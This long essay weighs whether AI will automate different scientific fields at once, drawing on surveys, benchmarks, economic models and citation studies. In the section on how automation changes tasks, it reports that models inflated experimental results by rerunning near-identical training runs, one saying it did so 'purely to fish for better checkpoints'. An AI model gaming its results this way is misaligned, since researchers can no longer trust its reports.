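Some of AI's best scientific results came from specialized models. *AutoResearch AI* describes AlphaFold as highly capable within a relatively narrow and well-specified problem. AlphaFold can't read a paper or choose a drug target, and neither can the Google DeepMind model that forecasts hurricanes so well. Its developers trained it on weather data, and a language model that had only read about hurricanes could not match its forecasts, however much it reasoned.

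A general ability to do science could consist largely of knowing which tool to use, when to distrust it and how to build a new one. A general model doesn't have to predict a protein's shape unaided, any more than a biologist does. Claude, for example, designed protein binders by running specialist software and choosing among the results. If general ability works this way, science might not need a separate breakthrough for each specialist ability.

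A general model could write the program for a new specialist tool like AlphaFold in an afternoon, but it would have nothing to train the program on without a dataset like the Protein Data Bank. Fields that already have good specialist tools may therefore benefit from a general model years before fields that don't.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can recognise a friend's face but can't explain how. He called this tacit knowledge and thought scientists relied on it constantly.

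In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. He found that no laboratory had succeeded by using the available articles alone, even though they were detailed. The scientists who got a laser to work had all been in contact with people who already had a working one, and others failed even with that help.

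He later described a case that took much longer to resolve. Physicists in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals could keep vibrating for a remarkably long time. For about 20 years, Western laboratories could not reproduce their measurements. A group in Glasgow reproduced them after working alongside the Russians, whose techniques included greasing the thread that held the crystal, sometimes by running it across the bridge of the nose.

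An AI trained on published articles would start in the same position as the unsuccessful laser builders. It might understand the theory of lasers very well and still not know which of the many details left out of the articles mattered. If much of laboratory science is like this, we can't infer much about an AI's ability at the bench from how well it does on written tests.

However, computers now do extremely well at Polanyi's own example, recognising faces, even though nobody managed to write down the rules. Developers showed them millions of pictures instead. An AI could learn bench skills in a similar way from videos, instrument records and its own attempts with a robot. It could also try a hundred unmentioned details one after another, which a busy physicist rarely has time to do. Once one robot had learned the trick with the thread, developers could copy the skill to every other robot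 without anyone having to travel to Moscow.

So learning tacit knowledge probably takes the same kind of intelligence as the rest of science, but it also takes examples, which hardly exist yet for most laboratory work. Mathematicians have tacit knowledge too, such as a sense of which approach is promising, but much more of their work is written down, where a model can learn from it.

### The survey's levels of autonomy

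*AutoResearch AI* assesses most directly how the fields differ. The survey sorts research into five levels, from work that people do alone (L0) to research that AI carries out from start to finish without needing people for ordinary progress (L4). At L2, AI does a substantial part of the work but people decide whether the results are right. At L3, AI runs most of the project and people step in when something unusual happens.

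The May 2026 survey puts even the most complete research systems at L2 and concludes that the practical limit on autonomy is "strongly domain-conditioned". Mathematics and computing have moved fastest because computers can easily read, repeat and check the work. Laboratory biology, chemistry, medicine and the social sciences are further behind.

This gap widened over the following months, when AI produced results in mathematics that had no equivalent in clinical medicine. Most of OpenAI's October results in mathematics came from a single prompt, and a proof assistant could check many of them, so it is hard to describe them as the work of AI under step-by-step human supervision.

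However, the survey attributes the gap to physical experiments, late results, mixed kinds of evidence, ethical limits and the need for somebody to be accountable, which have little to do with intelligence. A brilliant human researcher who moved from mathematics to cardiology would face all of these obstacles. An AI could be equally able in both fields and still work alone in one long before the other. The survey is therefore strong evidence against a single date for autonomous research but only weak evidence against a single general ability.

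### How far apart the subjects can be

Test scores avoid most of those obstacles because the tests don't involve patients or lab work. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, which specialists wrote to be hard for people from other fields even with internet access. In September 2024 OpenAI published scores by subject for GPT-4o and o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

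| | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 |

All three scores rose, as expected if one ability matters in every subject. But biology had been the model's best subject, and after the change it was far behind physics. The gap between the best and worst subjects also grew, from 21 points to 28. One likely reason is that o1's training had made it better at long calculations, which physics questions often need, while many biology questions depend more on knowing the right fact.

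The biology figures are uncertain because only 19 questions are about biology. About five more correct answers would have given biology the same gain as physics. Leading models have since passed 90% on the whole test, so it can no longer show much difference between subjects, even though models may still be much better at some than others.

### One factor and several dates

The evidence makes a substantial shared ability fairly likely, at least for the reading, reasoning and planning parts of research. One model does useful work in many fields, scores in different fields rise together, and training in one subject can improve performance in others. There is much less evidence about bench work and choosing research questions, which the tests barely cover.

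But suppose the strongest possible case for one ability were true, and a single number fully determined how well a model did in every field. The table uses Epoch AI's formula to show what would follow, with invented values for three kinds of work and the assumption that capability starts at 0 today and rises by one unit a year.

| | Difficulty (*D*) | Sharpness (*a*) | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
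|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 2 | 1 | 2 years | 4.2 years |
| Planning chemical reactions | 5 | 1 | 5 years | 7.2 years |
| Designing ecological surveys | 5 | 0.4 | 5 years | 10.5 years |

A better model is better at all three, so the three share a perfect common factor. Yet AI reaches 90% in theorem proving more than six years before it does in ecology. It reaches 50% at planning reactions and designing surveys in the same year, but reaches 90% at them more than three years apart. Correlations don't show these gaps because they measure only whether scores move together, not how high they are.

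A forecaster could still learn a lot from a common factor. If capability rose half as fast, every date in the table would be twice as far away, so news about progress in one field would be a reason to revise the forecasts for all of them. A forecaster who knew the difficulty of each field could turn one forecast of capability into a list of dates. But nobody yet knows those difficulties for real research, and a model's score on a test of survey design would not account for the ten summers needed to carry out the survey.

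## Measuring automation by research task instead of by discipline

AI may be able to design an ecological survey long before it can do much of the ten summers of fieldwork needed to carry it out, though both are part of ecology. Forecasters could therefore ask when AI will automate each *research task*, such as choosing a question, designing a test, running it or interpreting the result, instead of when it will automate ecology or chemistry. They could then measure how far automation has gone by counting the tasks that AI can do.

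### How much each field uses AI

So far, researchers have mostly measured AI's spread through science by discipline. Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024), in *Oil & Water?*, searched the abstracts of about 80 million papers in 20 fields for terms such as "machine learning", from a list that experts helped refine. Nearly 9% of the papers from 2022 contained at least one of the terms, and engagement with AI had grown about thirteenfold since 1985.

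That count includes work by a philosopher who criticises AI as well as work by a chemist who uses it to predict reactions. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) tried to count only works that used AI as a research method. They analysed 227 million works from 1960 to 2024, in 46 fields and subfields. A language model picked out the sentences in each abstract that described methods, then judged whether each method was AI. In a sample of 911 abstracts that people also read, the model found 96% of the works that used AI, and 83% of the works it classified as using AI did so.

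The table gives their results for 2024, as a share of the works that reported any method.

| Domain | Works using AI methods | Leading field |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 10.7% | Computer science, 23.5% |
| Life sciences | 4.4% | Neuroscience, 10% |
| Health sciences | 3.8% | Cardiology, 5.4% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.8% | Business and management, 5.7% |

In ecology the share was below 1%.

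These figures are probably too low, because abstracts leave out many methods. Castro-Torres and colleagues analysed about 348,000 articles from the journal *PLOS One* and found AI methods in 7.6% of the full texts but only 2.1% of the abstracts. They doubt that science as a whole uses AI as much as the full texts suggest, because the journal publishes unusually quantitative work.

The ranking also depends on where researchers draw the boundaries between disciplines. The physical sciences come first here, but they came last in Stanford HAI's figures for 2025. One likely reason is that Castro-Torres and colleagues group computer science and engineering with the physical sciences.

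Even a perfect count of the papers that use AI would not measure how much of the research was automated. An ecologist might have AI identify the wolves in 100,000 trail camera photographs, which saves weeks of work. The paper counts as using AI, although the ecologist chose the valley, placed the cameras and decided what the result meant. It would count the same if AI had done all of that too. If the share of ecology papers using AI rose from 1% to 10%, the reason might only be that ten times as many ecologists were using AI to sort photographs.

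Mathematics shows how misleading these figures can be. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that AI use grew exponentially up to 2024 in almost every field they examined, with mathematics the main exception. Mathematicians also seemed slow to use AI for writing. Jedlička's *Quo Vadis?* (2026) cites estimates that by September 2024 AI had helped to write as much as 22% of published work in computer science but only about 9% in mathematics. Two years later, AI was proving some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. A forecaster who ranked disciplines by AI use would have had no reason to expect this.

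### Four stages of research

The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: finding a question, having an idea, designing something to test and testing it. The work at each stage depends on what the researchers want to produce.

| Stage | Developing a drug | Explaining a surprise | Proving a theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | No known molecule attaches to a faulty protein | An observation conflicts with existing theory | A conjecture has no proof |
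| Idea | A class of molecules that might work | A possible explanation | An approach to the proof |
| Design | Particular molecules to try | An experiment that could test the explanation | The structure of the proof |
| Test | Seeing whether a molecule attaches | Running the experiment | Checking that the proof is correct |

Agrawal and colleagues then express the number of successes per scientist in a given period as a product:

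α × β*A* × γ × δ.

Here α is the chance that a team finds a question during the period. The chance that it then has a workable idea is β*A*, which grows with the stock of existing ideas, *A*. The chance that a single test succeeds is γ, and each scientist can do δ tests.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a team finds a question in half of all months and has a workable idea for 40% of its questions. One test in 100 succeeds, and each scientist does ten tests a month. Each scientist then averages 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.02 successes a month, or one every 50 months. If AI raised the success rate of tests to one in ten, a success would take five months. Even finding a question every month would only double output.

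AI might have large effects at one stage of research and small effects at another. AlphaFold and similar systems mostly help with design. Agrawal and colleagues attribute to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, three conditions that make a problem suitable for AI: too many combinations to try them all, a clear measure of success, and enough data, real or simulated, to train a model. Choosing a molecule often meets all three conditions, but deciding which disease to study does not.

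Metal-organic frameworks illustrate the difference between having an idea and designing something to test. These materials are crystals full of large cavities, and work on them earned three chemists the 2025 Nobel Prize. Richard Robson came up with the original idea by combining the structure of diamond with the attraction between ions and molecules. His idea made an enormous number of materials possible. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech later used 40 million simulations to train a model that searches among them for materials that could remove carbon dioxide from the air. Critics doubted that the model's candidates would bind the gas well enough, and one wished that the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A team member replied that the team had wanted to try out techniques rather than conclusively identify new materials.

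Agrawal and colleagues contrast biology with physics. Biologists have huge collections of genetic sequences and protein structures, so a model can learn which designs tend to work. Theoretical physicists have few observations that contradict their theories, so there is less for AI to find at the question stage. They also search among concepts, with little data on what makes one successful. AI programs that look for equations in data have rediscovered known laws but struggle to produce fundamentally new ones.

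AI is already very useful in experimental physics. At the Large Hadron Collider, it sorts through trillions of particle collisions to select which ones to keep. That work may have more in common with a biologist's search through millions of genomes than with a theorist's attempt to explain gravity. This is one of the better arguments for measuring automation by task, since a single figure for physics would average two very different kinds of work.

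Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgement will remain hard for AI to match across the full range of scientific tasks for about ten years. Some of their assessments are already out of date. In March 2026 they wrote that a mathematician must supply the high-level intuition for a proof, but by October AI was producing many proofs from a single prompt. The four stages may still be a useful way to divide up research, even if AI's abilities at each stage change within months.

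### How much faster a whole project goes

The product measures output per scientist. To find out how much sooner a project finishes, we also need to know how its time divides among tasks. Let *f* be the share of the original time that a task takes, and *s* how many times faster AI makes it. A task that took 30% of the time and now goes three times faster takes 10% of the original time. Adding up what remains of every task gives the new length of the project, so the whole project speeds up by

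1 / (*f*₁/*s*₁ + *f*₂/*s*₂ + …).

Engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. The table applies it to two invented projects in which AI does not speed up the experiments themselves.

| | Chemistry project | Software project |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on experiments | 60% | 10% |
| Time spent on everything else | 40% | 90% |
| Speed-up if everything else goes 20 times faster | 1.6 times | 6.9 times |
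| Speed-up if everything else takes no time at all | 1.7 times | 10 times |

For the chemistry project, the sum is 0.6/1 + 0.4/20, or 0.62, which gives a speedup of 1/0.62, or about 1.6. The software project spends a tenth of its time waiting for programs to run, so its sum is 0.1 + 0.045, or 0.145, which gives a speedup of about 6.9. The AI speeds up the software project more than four times as much as the chemistry project, although it is equally good at its work in both. With the AI, experiments take up 97% of the chemistry project's remaining time, so a far better AI would make almost no difference unless it could also speed up the experiments.

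Counting automated tasks is useful only together with the share of time each task takes. Suppose each of the two projects consists of ten tasks, and AI speeds up all of them except running the experiments. A forecaster who counts tasks would report 90% automation for both, even though one project goes 1.6 times faster and the other 6.9 times.

Those shares can be small for the tasks that AI does best. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, an essay on biomedical research, describes a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Making them 100 times faster shortens the project by slightly less than 5%. Much of the remaining time is spent on things outside the four stages. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months, and researchers then wait for ethics committees, for legal agreements between universities, and for mice with the right genes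 to breed and sometimes to grow old.

Researchers have begun to measure *s* directly. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by the AI evaluation group METR, participants had eight working hours to make a program for training AI run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. If such work takes up a fifth of a project and nothing else changes, switching models speeds up the whole project by only about 10%.

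### Different tasks within AI research

The most detailed list of research tasks so far is in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which covers research on AI itself. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs. Economists use it to study automation, but its tasks are too broad to measure the automation of AI research. One task, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could cover almost everything an AI engineer does.

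Epoch AI instead lists over sixty tasks in six categories and rates how far current AI automates each on a scale from 0 to 5. A rating of 2 means AI helps with parts of the task while a person does most of the work. A 4 means AI does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and a 5 means it needs little or no human involvement. The ratings are Epoch AI's own estimates, which it describes as quite subjective, but experiments by several groups suggest that the differences between tasks are real.

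In one of these experiments, the AI company Prime Intellect asked agents to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting method took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 after almost nine days, which closed 82% of the gap. The agents did well by choosing and combining techniques similar to ones people had already published, and none of them invented a fundamentally new method.

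Fable 5 did far worse when it had to invent a method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips to find a new training technique that improved on a strong existing one. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Owen's full report (2026).

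The two percentages for Fable 5 aren't directly comparable, because each depends on how large the human improvement was. But the gap between 82% and 2% is probably too large to be explained by that alone. A lack of good checks can't explain it either, since a computer could score the results in both experiments. The experiments differed in whether the model could succeed by recombining known methods.

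Newer models still failed to match the human method, even though they had probably read about it during training. Owen and Bye concluded from this that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

This seems to conflict with the study by Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents did all the engineering for two AI research projects. One explanation is that "engineering" covers tasks of differing difficulty. The agents could repair broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments, which is easier than getting a delicate new method to work as well as its inventors did.

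The two projects also show which tasks the agents did poorly. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on AI models, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who had already studied the same questions were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and thought the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first attempts. But the agents then tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and abandoned the ideas too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

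The agents also asked AI reviewers to criticise their drafts. The reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but mixed the most serious ones in with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. The experts scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

The experts knew that AI had written the papers, which may have affected their scores. However, a second test with a different model and software produced almost all of the same failures. Twelve of the study's co-authors had made predictions beforehand, and nearly all of those who answered expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of technical errors. They were too pessimistic about the agents' engineering, though many correctly expected the agents to show poor judgement. People who assume that AI is equally good at every task may therefore underrate it at some tasks and overrate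 it at others.

AI does much better when somebody has already defined the problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable faults in small models, such as deceiving users or flattering them. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

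Judging which research is worth doing seems to be much harder for AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing. With so few pairs, 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it, so this ability does not seem to have improved along with the others.

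All of these results could soon be out of date, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. But a single date for automated AI research has to cover both a task that AI already does better than experienced researchers and one that it does barely better than chance. If fields as different as ecology and medicine contain a similar range, dividing science into disciplines is too coarse to produce a clear date for any of them.

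### When one name covers different skills

Designing an experiment is clearly a different task in different fields, so a list of tasks may not solve this problem. A chemist chooses the starting materials, a solvent and a temperature, and if the reaction fails, can change the temperature and try again the next day. An ecologist planning a ten-year study of wolves has to choose sites that will still be comparable at the end, and may not discover a mistake until the eighth year, when it is too late to start again.

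An AI could learn the chemist's task by planning thousands of reactions and seeing which ones work, but nobody could give it thousands of finished ten-year wolf studies to learn from. Progress on one kind of design may therefore be weak evidence about the other, even if a list of research tasks calls both "design". Agrawal and colleagues' stages have the same problem, because "design" means proposing molecules in drug development but planning an experiment in explanatory science. AlphaFold's success is much more relevant to proposing molecules than to planning experiments.

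Epoch AI's sensible rule for such cases is to split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. This makes the list longer within AI research, but across all of science it would also create separate entries for designing experiments in chemistry, ecology, medicine and other fields. With 60 tasks and 46 fields, the list could have as many as 2,760 entries, and it would again be divided by discipline, which it was supposed to avoid.

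The splits could follow research tasks instead of disciplines. An ecologist who grows bacteria in flasks can repeat an experiment within days, so their design work is closer to a chemist's than to a wolf ecologist's. A better list might describe tasks by how soon researchers learn whether they were right, whether they can repeat the attempt, and how many earlier examples exist. "Designing an experiment that gives an answer within a week" could then be one task in dozens of fields. Forecasters could test whether such a description is useful by checking whether a model that improves at the task in chemistry also improves at it in microbiology.

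### How automation changes the tasks

The speed-up formula assumes that AI changes how fast people do each task but not how much of it they have to do. In practice, the tasks depend on one another. The quality of a design, for example, may affect how many experiments are needed. AI can also create new work. The table shows how much this matters in the two invented projects when AI makes everything except the experiments 20 times faster.

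| | Chemistry project | Software project |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of experiments | 1.6 times faster | 6.9 times faster |
| Half as many experiments | 3.1 times faster | 10.5 times faster |
| Twice as many experiments | 0.8 times as fast | 4.1 times faster |
| Same number, plus checking that takes 10% of the original time | 1.4 times faster | 4.1 times faster |

If AI's poor designs force the chemist to run twice as many experiments, the project takes longer than it did without AI, even though every task except running experiments goes 20 times faster. If good designs halve the number of experiments, the project goes almost twice as fast as the simple formula predicts. The quality of AI's work on one task can therefore matter more than its speed on all the others, but a count of automated tasks would be the same in every case.

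The extra checking in the last row is realistic. Both models in Owen and Bye's experiment inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model that happened to score well). Researchers had to check everything the models submitted. Agrawal and colleagues cite a similar effect in biology. A 2024 study by Cavalli found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold appeared, because they needed people to test and interpret its predictions.

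Researchers may also do more of a task once it becomes easier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, as use of the company's coding agent and available computing power also increased. If those researchers are asking more questions instead of finishing the same projects sooner, the formula will leave out part of the benefit.

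People can reorganize the slow tasks too. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes a San Francisco start-up called Capable, which says it can go from designing a drug with AI to experimental data within 24 hours. The company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its procedures in advance and keeps veterinarians on standby. Most of the time saved comes from changes that any well-funded laboratory could make, rather than from AI, so the 60% in the chemistry example could change.

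Other tasks may disappear without AI ever learning to do them. Epoch AI's example is writing a memo that summarises a project's main findings, which AI systems may not need if they can share information another way. Epoch AI also acknowledges that AI might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, in which case a list based on what people do today "would completely miss the action". A forecaster who fixed the list in 2026 might find a few years later that AI did nearly everything on it, while scientists spent most of their time checking AI's results, which had taken up little of their time in 2026.

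## How fields depend on one another

The slowest part of a project may be work in another field. A biologist who wants to watch a protein move inside a living cell may have to wait until physicists and engineers build a better microscope, however quickly AI does the rest of her work. If most of science is like this, researchers in the fields that AI speeds up will soon be waiting for results from the fields it doesn't, and all fields will eventually progress at a similar pace. A single date for automated science might then be fairly accurate, although it would be a late one. If fields mostly don't need one another, mathematics could advance quickly for decades while ecology changes little.

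### A formula for combining fields

Economists have a standard formula for combining inputs that depend on one another. Applied to science, it gives the overall speed of progress as

*A* = (*w*₁*a*₁^*r* + *w*₂*a*₂^*r* + …)^(1/*r*).

Here *a*₁ is the first field's speed as a multiple of its speed today, and *w*₁ is its weight, or how much it matters to the total. The weights add up to 1. *r* determines how easily extra progress in one field makes up for missing progress in another.

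Take two fields with equal weights. AI makes the first one faster and leaves the second unchanged.

| *r* | Total if the first field is 100 times faster | Total if the first field is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | No limit |
| 0 | 10 | No limit |
| −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −2.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

When *r* is 1, the total is the ordinary average of 100 and 1. Measuring science by the number of published papers in effect sets *r* to 1, because an extra mathematics paper makes up for a missing ecology paper. The formula divides by zero when *r* is 0, but the total approaches √100 × √1, or 10, as *r* approaches 0.

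When *r* is −1, the total is 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/1), or 1.98. The calculation is the same as for a single project that spends half its time on each of two tasks. This value of *r* suits results that need both fields. A new stroke drug, for example, needs a molecule and a trial, and a thousand extra molecules don't replace the trial. With any negative *r*, the unchanged field limits the total. When *r* is −1 the limit is 2, so making the first field a million times faster would add almost nothing.

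The same AI could therefore make science 50 times as fast or only twice as fast, depending on *r*. There is no good estimate of *r* for the sciences, but economists have tried to estimate it for the economy as a whole.

### Weak links in the economy

Chad Jones has used this formula to quantify his argument about weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat the economy's output as a combination of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. Instead of *r*, they use the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms switch between inputs when prices change. If σ is 0.5 and one input becomes 10% more expensive relative to another, firms use about 5% less of it relative to the other. Since *r* = (σ − 1)/σ, a σ of 0.5 corresponds to an *r* of −1. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, which gives the bottom row of the table.

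Jones and Tonetti have two main reasons for choosing such a low value of σ. Other economists have estimated how easily firms replace workers with machines, and mostly found a σ between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat those estimates as upper limits on σ between tasks, because they include cases where a firm automates a task that people used to do, which makes switching look easier.

The other reason is the trend in spending on computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If cheap computing easily took the place of everything else, firms would have spent a growing share on it. This is good evidence about computers up to the early 2020s, but weaker evidence about AI, because the figures stop before most of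 the recent spending on data centres.

Jones illustrates the consequences with software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP. If every task software does today became free and unlimited, output would rise to 1/0.98 of its present level with a σ of 0.5. As Jones told an audience in May, "we'd be just 2% richer". Even with a σ of 0.75, the gain would be only about 6%.

The value of σ matters much more when machines take over larger parts of the economy. Jones and Tonetti also imagine machines with unlimited productivity taking over half of all paid work, which accounts for about a third of GDP. Output would rise by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, rise by half if it is 0.5, and more than triple if it is 0.75.

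The software example covers only the tasks that software already does and holds everything else fixed. People who expect AI to transform the economy usually imagine it taking over new tasks and inventing better machines. Jones and Tonetti include both effects in their simulations, where new ideas lead to more automation and automation leads to more ideas. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in business generally, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. In that scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

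These dates aren't very reliable. Jones and Tonetti label the paper preliminary, and by May, Jones's slides showed growth of 13% by 2040 in the faster case. According to Balsinde's summary of a February talk, *Past Automation and Future AI*, machines had improved at their tasks 5% a year faster than people since 1950. In the March draft, the figure is at least 3.6 percentage points. That estimate depends on an AI model's estimates of which tasks people had automated by each decade. If automation was half as fast as the model estimated, it falls to 0.1 percentage points.

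The general claim that inputs are hard to replace has better support than any of the dates. But it concerns tasks such as welding and selling. The simulations treat all of science as one stock of ideas, so they can't show whether one field, such as chemistry, holds back another, such as ecology.

### Replies to the weak-link argument

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) considers the model a reasonable account of past growth but doubts it will change the minds of people who expect AI to speed growth up. He was responding to an earlier version of the model, in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and growth might visibly explode some time after 2100.

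One of his objections is that new ideas in the model improve machines at every task together. In practice, when one task delays all the others, people can earn a lot by speeding up that task. This is a strong point about science too. If mathematicians had more proofs than anyone could use while chemists waited for better instruments, funders and AI developers would have good reason to work on instruments. But incentives help most where somebody can think of a faster way to get the same answer. Drug companies have for decades had an enormous incentive to shorten trials, yet the average trial got longer.

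Coey also notes that the model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. It doesn't include digital workers either, whose number could grow with investment much faster than the human population. He concedes that these additions are far easier to suggest than to model.

Peter McCluskey heard Jones speak and replied in July on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He thinks he and Jones disagree almost entirely because they expect such robots at different times. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may still do for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a confused patient through the night. McCluskey expects AI to be better than people by about 2030 at whichever of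 these tasks growth requires. He adds that the model's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

If McCluskey is right about robots, much of the slow growth in the simulations disappears, because the weak links in the model are tasks that people do. He also writes that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, but that doesn't follow, because the formula applies to any slow input. McCluskey himself expects other limits after 2030, such as energy. In science, the slow input is often time, as in a stroke trial.

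### What citations reveal about links between fields

Some pairs of fields depend on each other closely and others hardly at all, so a single value of *r* for all of science would hide these differences. Citations show roughly which fields depend on each other, because researchers cite earlier papers they built on, and patent applicants have to cite earlier patents or research.

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used both kinds of citation in *The Dual Frontier* (2017) to measure how many steps separate a scientific paper from a patent. If a patent cites the paper directly, the distance is one. If a patent cites a second paper that cites the first, the distance is two. Kellogg Insight, a magazine from the business school where both men worked, reports that the links between science and invention were much more widespread than they had expected. About 80% of papers with at least one citation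 eventually led to a patent, most often in two to four steps. Computer science and materials science were among the closest fields to patents, and mathematics was among the farthest.

A field can be distant from the others and still be useful to them. Bernhard Riemann described the geometry of curved spaces in 1854. Einstein used that geometry in his 1915 theory of gravity, which engineers now use to correct the clocks on GPS satellites. But getting from Riemann's geometry to GPS took more than a century and a great deal of physics and engineering. If AI produced a hundred times as much mathematics, somebody would still have to do the work in other fields needed to apply it.

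Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, used 1.8 million American patents to test whether progress in one field predicts later progress in the fields that build on it. From citations between 1975 and 1994, they measured how much each area of technology drew on every other area and how many years the ideas took to arrive. They then predicted each area's patenting from 1995 to 2004 using only earlier patents in the other areas.

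For example, inventors patented coatings and nuclear and X-ray technology at similar rates in 1975–1984. The main outside source of ideas for coatings was a miscellaneous group of chemical technologies, while for nuclear and X-ray technology it was electrical measurement. Each source supplied about a quarter of the area's outside ideas. Over the next decade, patenting grew much faster in the chemical group than in electrical measurement. After 1995, patenting of coatings grew twice as fast as patenting of nuclear and X-ray technology.

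Across all areas, the predictions explained 55% of the variation in patenting, partly because large areas tend to stay large. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared each area only with its own usual level, the predictions explained 14%. The direction of the links also supports their interpretation. As they explain on VoxEU, patents in the areas that supply ideas predict later patents in the areas that use them, but not the reverse. If a shared boom explained the link, the prediction would probably have worked in both directions.

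Most areas drew on a small number of others. Twenty of the several hundred detailed classes typically supplied 80% of a class's outside citations, and only the ten most important clearly affected its later patenting. Kerr writes in the summary *Innovation network* that advances can matter a great deal to neighbouring fields but rarely to those very far away. The pattern of citations between areas also changed slowly, so a forecaster in 1985 could have used it to predict which areas would depend on one another ten years later.

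These results suggest that a slow field doesn't hold back all of science, because most fields don't use its results. But each field depends on the few others that supply its ideas, and a delay in one of them probably affects it.

Patents are only a partial guide to science. Acemoglu and colleagues found that their results depended on including at least some computing and communications technologies, which grew unusually fast in those years. Adam Jaffe and colleagues surveyed about 380 American inventors in 2000 and found that roughly half of the patent citations they asked about reflected no real influence. Researchers also rarely cite everything they depend on. For example, a biologist may use a microscope every day without citing the optics behind it.

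### Tools that spread and theorems that don't

AlphaFold, an advance in structural biology, is the clearest recent case of progress in one field removing obstacles in others. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's work on science, reports in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026) that more than three million scientists in 190 countries have used its database of predicted protein structures, including for work on malaria and on enzymes that break down plastic. Within a few years, his team had also used AlphaFold to build AlphaMissense, a tool for geneticists that predicts whether a change to a single amino acid is likely to cause disease. It combines the protein's structure with evidence of how little that position has changed during evolution.

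Other scientists could use AlphaFold without understanding how it works, and they already had questions that a protein's structure would help answer. Theoretical advances often have neither advantage. In 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published a method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in about *n*^2.376 steps, instead of the usual *n*³. Computers that train AI spend most of their time multiplying matrices, but engineers have never used the method because it beats simpler ones only on matrices far too large for any computer. It had the lowest known exponent for about 20 years and mattered almost entirely to theorists.

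Kohli's team tries to choose problems like protein structure. They look for bottlenecks whose solution would lead to a cascade of discoveries in other areas. Kohli calls these "root node" problems, after the root of a tree diagram, from which every branch grows. He then asks which of them scientists agree are out of reach of traditional methods for the next decade.

This is probably a good way to choose projects, and it is an example of the directed innovation Coey had in mind. But a problem can be a root node without suiting AI as well as protein structure did. Reliable surrogate endpoints would also unblock a lot of medical research, but the data needed to find them come from long trials.

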